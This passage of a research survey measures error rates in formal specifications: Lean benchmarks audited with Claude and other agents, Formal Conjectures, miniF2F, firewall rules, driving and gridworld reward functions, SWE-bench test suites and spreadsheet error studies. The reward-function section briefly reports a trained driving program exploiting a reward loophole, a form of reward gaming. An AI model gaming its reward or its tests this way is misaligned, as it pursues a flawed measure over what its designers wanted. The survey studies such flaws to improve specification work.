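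Notation problems of this kind affected 48 of the 80 faulty references. Others came from Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0, or from functions that return a default value when a list item doesn't exist. The meaning was wrong in 34 references, including two that also had a notation problem. One specification described decrypting a message instead of encrypting it, and another required the smallest prime instead of the largest.

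### How the count depends on the search

Earlier searches for errors in CLEVER found far fewer. Feng and colleagues used property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Feng and colleagues flagged 18 entries, 16 of them because the specification's requirements on the result were too weak. The developers of Goedel-Code-Prover ran random tests on specifications and programs together and found counterexamples for 10 entries.

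| Search | Entries flagged | Share of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests of specification and program together | 10 | 6% |
| Property-based tests of the specification | 18 | 11% |
| Claude's attempts to prove programs correct against the references | 44 | 27% |
| Claude's comparison of its own specifications with the references, first run | 67 | 42% |
| All of Claude's runs, after human review | 81 | 50% |

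Every row covers the same set of problems, apart from small fixes to things like test cases. Stopping after the property-based tests would have given an error rate of 11%, less than a quarter of the final figure.

The third row matters most to anyone who relies on verification. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the 81 faulty entries. For 34 of them, Claude wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the faulty specification. This happened for 13 of the 17 entries whose faults the auditors classed as weakening the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. A weak specification makes the proof easier, whereas a proof attempt is likely to fail if the specification is impossible to satisfy.

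The search can't explain every difference between error rates. In an earlier experiment, the auditors gave several automated provers the specifications and programs from two benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, without the English descriptions. The provers exposed errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries (35%) and 6 of 189 VERINA entries (3%). Some of these errors were in the programs rather than the specifications, and the CLEVER sample included only the entries that came with a program, plus six examples. Still, a tenfold difference under the same search suggests that VERINA's specifications are better, although comparing them with the English descriptions might reveal many more errors in them too.

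CLEVER was written with little feedback. Only 43 of its 161 entries came with a program in Lean, and only four with a complete proof that the program was correct. Even a complete proof did not guarantee a correct reference. Entry 72, one of those four, is among the 80 with a faulty reference, which a program that always answers "false" satisfies.

### Specifications written by AI agents

By their own account, the agents made fewer errors than the people who wrote the references. In the table, "valid" means that the agent compared its specification with the reference and judged its own to be an acceptable reading of the English.

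| Agent | Valid, first prompt | Valid, with guidelines | Valid in at least one run | Proved equivalent to a sound reference, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.2% | 76.4% | 87.0% | 51.3% |

The audit's headline figure of 98.8% counts an entry as a success if any of Claude's runs produced a valid specification. Claude had up to three runs per entry and could offer up to four versions in the last one. Someone who needs one specification would have to know which version to pick, so the second column is a better guide. It implies that 2.5% of Claude's specifications, 13% of GPT-5.4's and 24% of Kimi's were not valid. These percentages include cases where the agent ran out of time or gave up before reaching a verdict. Claude reported a fault in its own specification for only 2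 of the 161 entries in this run.

The same model wrote and judged each specification, although it did the judging in a fresh session. The auditors inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning sound, but the CLEVER team was asked only about the references, so Claude's specifications haven't had the same outside review. Later attempts to write programs and prove them correct also exposed some faults in Claude's specifications that the comparison had missed.

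The last column depends less on the agents' judgement, because it counts only machine-checked proofs of equivalence to one of the 80 references that survived the audit. With guidelines, Claude produced such proofs for 70% of these entries, while it judged 95% of its specifications for them valid. Its error rate on these entries could therefore be anywhere from 5% to about 30%, but is probably near the lower end, since Claude usually attributed the remaining differences to a second defensible reading.

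Some of those readings are hard to defend. The task in entry 32 is to find a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and the benchmark requires a rational answer. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root. But the real root of x³ + 2 isn't rational, so no program can satisfy such a specification. The reference avoids the problem by allowing an approximate root, although the English description doesn't include that allowance. In some runs the agents still classed this discrepancy as only a difference in reading.

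These results do not show that Claude is twenty times as reliable as a human author. The guidelines came from Claude's first attempt at the same 161 problems, with the examples removed, and the second prompt also supplied test cases. The agents could see Lean's error messages and search its library. HumanEval's exercises are short and have been public since 2021, and CLEVER appeared before the developers released these models, so the agents could have memorized the references. An agent that had done so should have repeated the references' mistakes, however, and this rarely happened.

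The human errors came mostly from pitfalls in Lean's notation, while nearly all of Claude's were errors of meaning, most often a missing requirement. With the guidelines, Claude stopped omitting requirements, but it omitted them again when the auditors asked for several readings of each problem. A check for suspicious notation would therefore have caught many of the human errors but hardly any of Claude's.

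### Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind. It consists of 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook results and tests of definitions. Researchers have used the collection to check major claims, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so an error in a statement could lead them to accept a proof of something other than the intended claim.

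The collection's maintainers call a formal statement that doesn't faithfully capture the intended mathematics a *misformalization*. They have fixed 291 of these and sorted them by origin:

| Where the error arose | Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of an accurate text | Syntactic: Lean parses an expression unexpectedly | 9 | 3% |
| | Semantic: a Lean type or operator behaves unexpectedly | 103 | 35% |
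| | Misrepresentation: for example, a wrong quantifier or a missing condition | 140 | 48% |
| Text leaves something out | Implicit convention | 23 | 8% |
| Text is wrong | Reporting: the literature repeats a statement incorrectly | 15 | 5% |
| | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

In 87% of cases, then, the source was accurate and explicit, and the mistake arose in translating it into Lean. One semantic error was in the definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

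`for every i, the coefficient of x^i is odd`

No polynomial meets this definition, although it looks right. It requires every coefficient to be odd, but in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. The polynomial x + 1, for example, has the coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Because no polynomial meets the definition, any claim about all polynomials that meet it is trivially true. The fix was to apply the requirement only to coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

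Errors in the source can be harder to fix, because the person writing the Lean may not know what the mathematician intended. Paul Erdős, for example, asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. Several attempts to write the question in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, so the website that catalogues Erdős's problems reworded it.

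The maintainers take more precautions than most specification authors can. Before the first release, outside experts in Lean audited the initial problems. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Contributors add small test theorems to check that new definitions behave as expected. AlphaProof, an automated prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements, including new submissions. When it succeeds, the cause is usually a misformalization rather than a mathematical discovery. These attempts can expose errors in the source as well as errors in translation.

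Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives 3.8%, but this is not an error rate. The 291 are errors that people found and fixed over the life of the project, so they are no longer in the current 7,559 statements, and they don't include errors that nobody has noticed. More than a third of those statements are tests or basic facts about definitions, nearly all of them with proofs. Without these, the same division gives 6.1%. The number of misformalizations can also differ from the number of faulty statements, because the faulty definition of odd coefficients would affect every statement that used it, and a single statement can need several corrections.

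An audit of 100 statements gives a better figure. The maintainers sampled these from all the statements except the open conjectures. Using earlier fixes, manual checks and language models, they found that 14 were unfaithful, which they call a lower bound. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 8% to 22%. Of the 14, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended.

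This 14% is a residual error rate, because the statements had already been through the project's review and release. It is nearly four times the 3.8%. The rate may be higher for substantial mathematics, since 43 of the 100 statements were tests or basic facts. If none of the 14 errors was among those, the rate for the other 57 statements would be 25%. The errors can't all be attributed to human authors working alone, because most recent statements involved AI tools, although contributors wrote the early ones by hand.

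### Faults in the English and in the Lean

miniF2F is an older collection of 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions, each with an English and a Lean version. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked both versions of every problem. They corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements, or over 61%. Their paper gives sizes for three groups of problems:

| Problem with the original Lean statement | Statements | Share of 488 |
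|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 16 | 3% |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 17% |
| Simplified | 88 | 18% |

miniF2F's error rate is therefore 3% or 61%, depending on what counts as an error. The 16 unprovable statements are clearly wrong. One is false for some negative numbers because Lean's power function defines their cube roots differently from school mathematics, and the reviewers proved it false with a counterexample. Another lacked a pair of parentheses. An earlier team had reported fixing only five unprovable statements, so here too a more thorough search found more errors.

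Only some of the simplified statements would be errors in a specification. One competition problem asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version leaves out the second part, which in a specification would be a missing requirement. In other cases the reviewers were stricter than a specification author needs to be. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where a line crosses a parabola, and the Lean version gives the points' coordinates as four variables. The reviewers classed it as excessively simplified because this makes the proof easier, although it still describes the same two points and the same distance.

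The English versions also had faults. Some left out conditions needed for the proof or gave a wrong answer. Others didn't specify what kind of number a variable stood for, included the options of a multiple-choice question, or left out an answer that the Lean version supplied. One problem used an infinite nested square root, written with three dots, which two AI translation systems failed to translate into Lean. When the reviewers replaced the dots with an explicit sequence and its limit, one of the two systems translated it correctly.

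The 61% is hard to interpret as an error rate for Lean authors because some of the 300 corrections may have begun with faults in the English. In one of their two corrected versions of the collection, Ospanov and colleagues repaired the English first and then changed the Lean to match. A Lean statement that faithfully translated a faulty English sentence would therefore still be counted among the corrections.

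### Human and automated judges of AI translations

The same review tested how well an automated judge can tell whether a Lean statement matches its English source. It used Herald and Kimina, two models trained to translate mathematics into Lean. The judge has one language model translate the Lean back into English and another compare the result with the original. Experts in Lean also checked the translations. For the 244 problems in the original test set, the two kinds of judge accepted these shares:

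| | Herald, one attempt | Herald, 128 attempts | Kimina, one attempt | Kimina, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 49.6% | 97.5% | 58.6% | 98.4% |
| Lean experts | 55.3% | 62.7% | 88.1% | 90.6% |

With one attempt per problem, the judge rejected too many translations, especially Kimina's. With 128 attempts, it accepted almost everything, including many translations by Herald that the experts rejected. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. But the experts looked only at the first translation that Lean accepted as legal, while the judge could probably approve any of the 128, so some of the gap between the judge and the experts may exist because they assessed different translations.

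These results are a reason to doubt the 98.8% from the CLEVER audit, which also relied on a model's judgement and counted the best of several attempts. The comparison is limited because the judge in the miniF2F review used older models and only compared two English texts, whereas Claude, in the CLEVER audit, had to support each claim of an error with an argument or a counterexample and could use Lean to check its reasoning. Even so, if a model both writes and approves a specification, someone who knows the requirement should read the final version.

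## Errors in firewall rules, reward functions and test suites

Network administrators write firewall rules, researchers who train AI systems write reward functions, and programmers write tests. All of these work as formal specifications because they tell a machine what it may do or what counts as success. Most people who write such instructions use neither temporal logic nor Lean. Auditors have found faults in anywhere from a sixth to all of the examples they examined. These figures are shares of whole rule sets, reward functions or test suites, because the audits give no usable error rate per rule, per number or per test.

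### Firewall rules

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks. An administrator gives it a list of rules, each allowing or blocking certain services (such as email or file sharing) between certain machines. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. They came from organizations in telecommunications, finance, healthcare and other industries, and from research labs, universities and security consultants. The smallest had 5 rules, the largest 2,671 and the average 144.

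Wool didn't know what each organization wanted its firewall to do, or even which machines were web servers. So, like an outside auditor, he looked for 12 types of error that violate widely accepted security guidelines, such as allowing people to manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection or allowing all services in from outside. He counted each type at most once per rule set.

One rule set had a single error, and all the others had more. Each of the two errors just described appeared in nearly 80% of the firewalls. Wool gives separate averages for older and newer versions of the software, which together imply that the average firewall had 7.7 of the 12 errors.

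One of the two most common errors was a rule that allows more than its author probably meant. To give staff internet access, an administrator lets internal machines connect to the destination "Any". But more than 86% of the firewalls had more than two network connections, and the third typically leads to a separate zone for the company's public servers. "Any" includes that zone, so the rule also gives staff unrestricted access to the servers, and it often gives the servers unrestricted access to the internal network. Wool concedes that this is the most subjective of his 12 errors, because an administrator can block the unwanted traffic with other rules.

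Some of the errors came from Check Point's own default settings, which in older versions included three overly broad rules. Version 4.1 changed these defaults and added a set-up wizard that could prevent two more errors. Together the changes could have prevented five errors, but the average fell only from 9.6 to 7.2. Wool attributes the smaller drop to administrators who upgraded from an older version and kept their old settings.

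Wool also measured the complexity of each rule set:

RC = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2

"Objects" are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules can refer to, and *i* is the number of network connections. The last term counts the pairs of connections that traffic can pass between. The number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5, or about 6 for a complexity of 100 and 8 for a complexity of 1,000. All the firewalls with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two other firewalls below 100 had at least six errors.

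Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's. He used a new list of 36 errors that applied to both makes of firewall, set out in full in a technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009). He still didn't know which machines were servers, so he used thresholds. For example, he counted it as an error to let web traffic in to more than 256 addresses, because few networks have hundreds of web servers.

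The results were similar. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which internet worms had often exploited. Newer software versions no longer had fewer errors than older ones. Wool attributes the earlier improvement to Check Point's better defaults, which didn't affect any of the 36 errors on the new list.

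Cisco's rule sets are structured differently from Check Point's, so Wool needed a new measure of complexity, FC. For Check Point, FC is the number of rules times the number of connections, plus the number of objects. For Cisco, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. The number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 errors for a complexity of 1,000 and 22 for 10,000. The formula gives about 14 errors at Check Point's median complexity of 1,117 and about 10 at Cisco's median of 315.

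The second study confirms the first, but it has the same author and the same kind of sample. The rule sets came from organizations that had paid for an audit or bought auditing software, and Wool acknowledges that they may have been worse than average. He also cofounded a company that sells such software, so he had an interest in finding errors. However, his use of published guidelines limited his freedom to choose what counted as an error.

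Dividing 7.7 errors by 144 rules gives about 5 per 100. This is close to the top of Panko's range for lines of code, but the two rates aren't comparable, because ten rules that let in any service count as one error, one bad rule can cause several errors, and some errors came from default settings instead of written rules.

The correlation between complexity and errors also doesn't show that administrators make more mistakes per rule as their rule sets grow, because a long rule set, like a large workbook, has more chances to contain each type of error. Wool recommends adding a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of extending the main one. By his formula, though, one firewall with a complexity of 1,000 has 14 errors, while ten with a complexity of 100 have 6 each. Splitting the rules may limit the damage from each error without reducing the number of errors.

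### Published reward functions for driving

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A formula, the *reward function*, gives it a numerical reward at each step, and the total over a run is the *return*. The designer has to choose a formula that gives better behaviour a higher return.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications in which researchers had trained programs to drive. They included every such publication they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialize in autonomous driving. This sample is better than Wool's because it didn't depend on volunteers. They studied ten arbitrarily chosen publications in detail and wrote to the authors for missing information. Most of the ten reward functions were short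 sums of three to five terms.

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, and failing any of the others is only a warning. The table shows the six checks for which they report numbers or cases, with the faults first:

| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
| A higher return for crashing than for staying parked | 7 of 9 |
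| More tolerance of crashes than the record of drunk 16- and 17-year-old US drivers | 9 of 9 |
| A loophole that trained programs exploited | 1 known case |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| An incomplete description of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

The first check is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers often add rewards that guide a program towards good habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, because the program then learns faster. But these habits can be wrong in some situations. One of the reward functions penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Researchers can add such guidance without changing which behaviour is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used guidance discussed whether theirs met this condition.

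The second check needs only arithmetic. It compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. One of the seven reward functions that failed came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of extra speed, and it subtracts 2 points for moving fully into the other lane or onto the sidewalk. Damage from collisions is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty is 0.00002 times the damage. For a one-kilometre route and a speed of 60 km/h, Knox and colleagues calculate these returns:

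| | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The reward function penalises wrecking the car as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash still earns less than a safe arrival, because it ends the drive and the car collects no more points. The function therefore favours safe driving if the program is capable of it, but if not, it favours driving and crashing over staying parked.

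Raising the penalty for a total wreck to 502 would fix the order, since the crash would then earn −1, but the penalty would still be far too lenient. A car that crashed on 1,000 of every 1,001 drives would have a positive average return, because its one successful drive would earn 1,003 points. The penalty would have to be about 100 million to make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 km.

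The third check, which tests for this kind of problem, calculates how often a car can crash before the reward function favours parking. One of the two reward functions that passed the second check, for turning at an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. It therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one turn in six. The other, the most cautious of the nine, favours driving at up to about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers.

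These calculations depend on assumed routes and speeds. They also weight all rewards equally, whereas the researchers who trained the programs usually gave later ones less weight. Knox and colleagues expect the overall results to hold under other assumptions. A different route clearly would not change the CARLA result, since even a car that crashed after ten metres would earn more than a parked one. One of the seven failures was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, and excluding it leaves 6 failures out of 8.

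A researcher might also defend a small penalty as a training aid, because a program that still drives badly may learn to avoid a large one by never moving. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small and rise to its proper value as the driving improves. Even so, some of the nine authors may have known that their formulas didn't express what they wanted from a real car, so the failure rates don't show how often researchers make mistakes when they try to write a complete objective.

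### Reward functions written for a known goal

An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by giving everyone the same goal. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities. They describe the participants as experts, but passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates.

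Each participant had an hour to train a program that moves around a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the program has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct reward function gives 1 whenever the program isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

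Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the goal. Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each participant's reward function. The function failed if, for any placement of the food and water, this behaviour did worse on the real goal than the best behaviour under the correct function. Twenty-five functions passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The positions changed at random between training runs, so a participant who happened to get easy layouts might have seen no sign of a problem.

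One participant chose these four rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best behaviour under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation shows why. A program that does this is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose that it instead walks to the food in the opposite corner, nine steps away in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used. The walk earns 2.7 points. It then eats for about ten steps, which earns 10, until it gets thirsty and has to walk back, which costs 9. The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. (The program can also get thirsty while drinking or on the way to the food. This lowers both figures but doesn't change which is higher.)

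The participant had reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Booth and colleagues report that 83% of participants chose numbers this way, by judging how good each state was, and that only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. They consider this the main cause of the faulty reward functions. The mistake resembles a missing `always` in a temporal logic formula, because in both cases the author thinks about single moments while the specification covers a whole run.

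It also shows why a reward function has no obvious error rate per element. None of the four numbers is wrong by itself. Whether 0.3 is too high depends on the other three numbers, on the distance to the food and on how quickly thirst returns.

Almost all the participants (93%) tried more than one reward function. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. But trying out a reward tests it together with a learning algorithm, and good results in one set-up are a poor guide to how the reward will do in another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same task by how well programs learned from them, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

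The participants ran into this problem too. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, because each final choice was compared with several earlier ones on three algorithms. The 53% figure is more relevant to specification authors, but it comes from a single artificial task, done in an hour, mostly by students.

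### Test suites for AI coding

A test suite is a set of tests, and a program has to pass all of them. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark for AI coding, takes its tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to fix the code without seeing the tests. SWE-bench then checks the model's fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

In 2024, OpenAI removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Any faults in these 500 therefore remained after review.

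OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82:

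- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution failed if it used any other name.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One set of tests covered three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the model received a description of only one.
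- The remaining 7 had various other faults.

Many of these tests suited the purpose for which the developers wrote them. A test that imports `get_annotation` is fine for checking a fix that contains a function of that name. It became a fault when somebody reused it as a specification for people and models who had never seen the fix. An author who reuses clauses from an older specification runs the same risk.

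The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to fail a task if its tests are unfair. The audit found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

Those 362 tasks are unlikely to have many tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 solved them consistently, but they could easily have tests that accept wrong ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project, SWE-ABS, that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the 30 highest-ranked entries. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. The 20% is a share of solutions, not tasks, and some of the new tests may be too strict, but the result suggests that auditing only failures misses many errors.

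OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 being judged broken. In another, five engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

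The engineers chose tests that were too weak as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

OpenAI reports no independent check of either audit, whereas the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted the findings about its own specifications. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because its models look better if the tasks they fail turn out to be unfair. But the second audit showed that OpenAI's own recommendation had been a mistake.

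Other groups have found many faults in the same 731 tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* mentions a revised version of the benchmark that began with 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a larger revision. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed the agent's findings. The team then ran four AI coding set-ups on every task and had a model judge whether a fault in the task had caused each failure.

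| Count | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported problems | 119 | 16% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, flagged in its audits | 200 | 27% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The two counts of 200 may cover different tasks, so their agreement does not confirm OpenAI's individual verdicts, but it does make OpenAI's estimate of about 30% more plausible. The 66% is a looser measure, because a team revising a benchmark may also repair tasks with minor defects. The team dropped only 89 of the 731 tasks as too bad or too hard to repair.

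## Kinds of error and which of them checking catches

An error rate counts a typing slip and a forgotten requirement as one error each. But a tool may reject the slip within seconds, while the forgotten requirement can go undetected by every check until the system is in use. So a specification author also needs to know which kinds of error people make and which kinds a check is likely to find.

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

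Researchers have classified spreadsheet errors in many ways and haven't agreed on one. Panko and Halverson proposed a widely used scheme in 1996. It sets aside bad habits that may cause trouble later, such as typing a number into a formula, and divides the errors that make a result wrong into three kinds. Panko gives the definitions, and the examples here come from the wall task:

- *Mechanical errors* are typing errors, clicks on the wrong cell and other simple slips. The author types 12 instead of 2 for the thickness of the wall.
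- *Logic errors* are wrong formulas, either because the author chose the wrong method or because they expressed the right one incorrectly. The author adds the length, height and thickness to get the volume.
- *Omission errors* are things missing from the spreadsheet that should be there. The author forgets that the crew has two people.

Panko and Halverson also distinguish logic errors by how easy they are to prove. A "Eureka" error is obvious once somebody points it out. A "Cassandra" error is hard to prove, and in their first study teammates often ignored people who warned them about one.

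The kinds of error can be hard to tell apart in a finished spreadsheet. Panko and Halverson each classified 209 errors from one experiment, and at first they disagreed about only one mistake. Three people had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, which one researcher called a logic error and the other a mechanical error. Either could be right, because typing the wrong sign and misunderstanding income can produce the same formula.

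Powell and colleagues object to the scheme because an auditor who finds a wrong financial formula can't tell whether its author mistyped something, misunderstood the finance or forgot a factor. For their audit of 50 workbooks, they instead used categories based on what an auditor can see, such as a reference to the wrong cell.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by what went wrong in the person's mind. A *mistake* is a wrong plan, however well the person carries it out. If the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, the error is a *slip* or a *lapse*. A slip is a wrong action, such as typing the wrong number, and a lapse is usually a failure of memory.

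In Reason's scheme, logic errors are mostly mistakes, but omissions and mechanical errors can each be one of two types. An omission is a mistake if the author misunderstood the task, and a lapse if they knew about the second worker and forgot. A mechanical error can be a slip or a lapse. When Panko reclassified the errors from 82 people's income statements, the 41% that had counted as mechanical split into 19% slips and 22% lapses. Many of the lapses happened while people were reading two years of labour and material costs from the task description. A specification author would make the same kind of error by reading "3 metres", remembering 5 and typing 5 as intended.

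The share of each kind of error depends a good deal on the classification scheme. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko divided errors from what appears to be the same collection into planning and execution errors. Only 16% were execution errors, close to the earlier share of slips. They counted any error made before the person started filling in the cell as a planning error, which presumably moved most of the lapses into that group.

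*Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* divides Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes into more detailed classes, based on a review of the software and psychology literature. It covers errors people make while working out what a program should do, which is closer to specification work than coding is. It also distinguishes the human error from the fault it causes. Classifications of errors in formal languages use other criteria. Greenman and colleagues sorted wrong LTL formulas by the misunderstanding behind them, and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures sorted misformalizations by where they arose.

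### How common each kind is

In *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, Panko and Halverson (2001) compared people working alone with groups of three. Panko's 2016 survey reports the kinds of error found in that experiment and in his later wall experiment with Sprague. The table also includes his first wall experiment and the 82 income statements.

| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
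|---|---|---|---|
| Panko and Halverson, alone or in groups | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Wall, Panko and Sprague | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| Wall, first experiment (30 errors) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Income statements (published shares add up to 90%) | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The wall task may have produced so many omissions because of its wording. The instructions say that crews of two will build the wall, and then that "Crews will work three eight-hour days to build either type of wall." The reader has to remember three numbers and multiply them. According to Panko, almost all the omissions in the experiment with Sprague were of one of these numbers. In his report on the first experiment, he had already suspected that the passage overloaded people's memory, and suggested that later experiments vary the wording. This explanation fits the errors well, but without such a test it is only plausible.

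The share of mechanical errors ranges from 0% to 41%, depending on the task and even on the wording of a sentence in it, so specification authors can't apply these percentages to their own work. An author who works from a dense requirements document is likely to leave things out.

### Why the field audit found so few omissions

In the audit of 50 workbooks, 13 of the 483 error instances (2.7%) were omissions. The share is about the same among wrong results alone (7 of 281). Both shares are far below the 21% to 57% in the experiments, but they don't show that people who build spreadsheets at work rarely leave things out.

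One reason for the difference is that Powell and colleagues defined an omission as a formula that is wrong because one of its input cells is blank. Forgetting the second worker on the wall would not count, because the spreadsheet would have no cell for the number of workers.

The auditors also had only the workbook. If a wall bid left out the second worker, they would have seen 24 hours of labour at $10 an hour, correctly multiplied, and nothing to suggest that a worker was missing.

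Omissions may still be less common in workplace spreadsheets than in the wall task. Hicks and two colleagues used Panko and Halverson's categories to inspect a large budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX. The developer explained each module to them first, so they had a better chance of noticing what was missing. Most of the errors they found were logic errors. But this was only one spreadsheet, and the developer's explanation could have left out the same things.

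### Which errors people find

Panko's survey gives an average detection rate of 60% for spreadsheets, but only 20% to 40% for a person working alone reading program code. His earlier *Thinking is Bad* gives 40% to 60% for code, and he doesn't explain the change. An author who relies on a single reader should expect about half the errors to remain, and possibly most.

The averages conceal large differences between errors. In a 2004 master's thesis, Anderson planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people to find them. They had nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average. He also ran 11 auditing tools on the same spreadsheet. Panko's survey mentions 14 errors, but the fuller account by Aurigemma and Panko lists 15, including these:

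| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| 25 typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
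| Average of all 15 | 37% | 27% |

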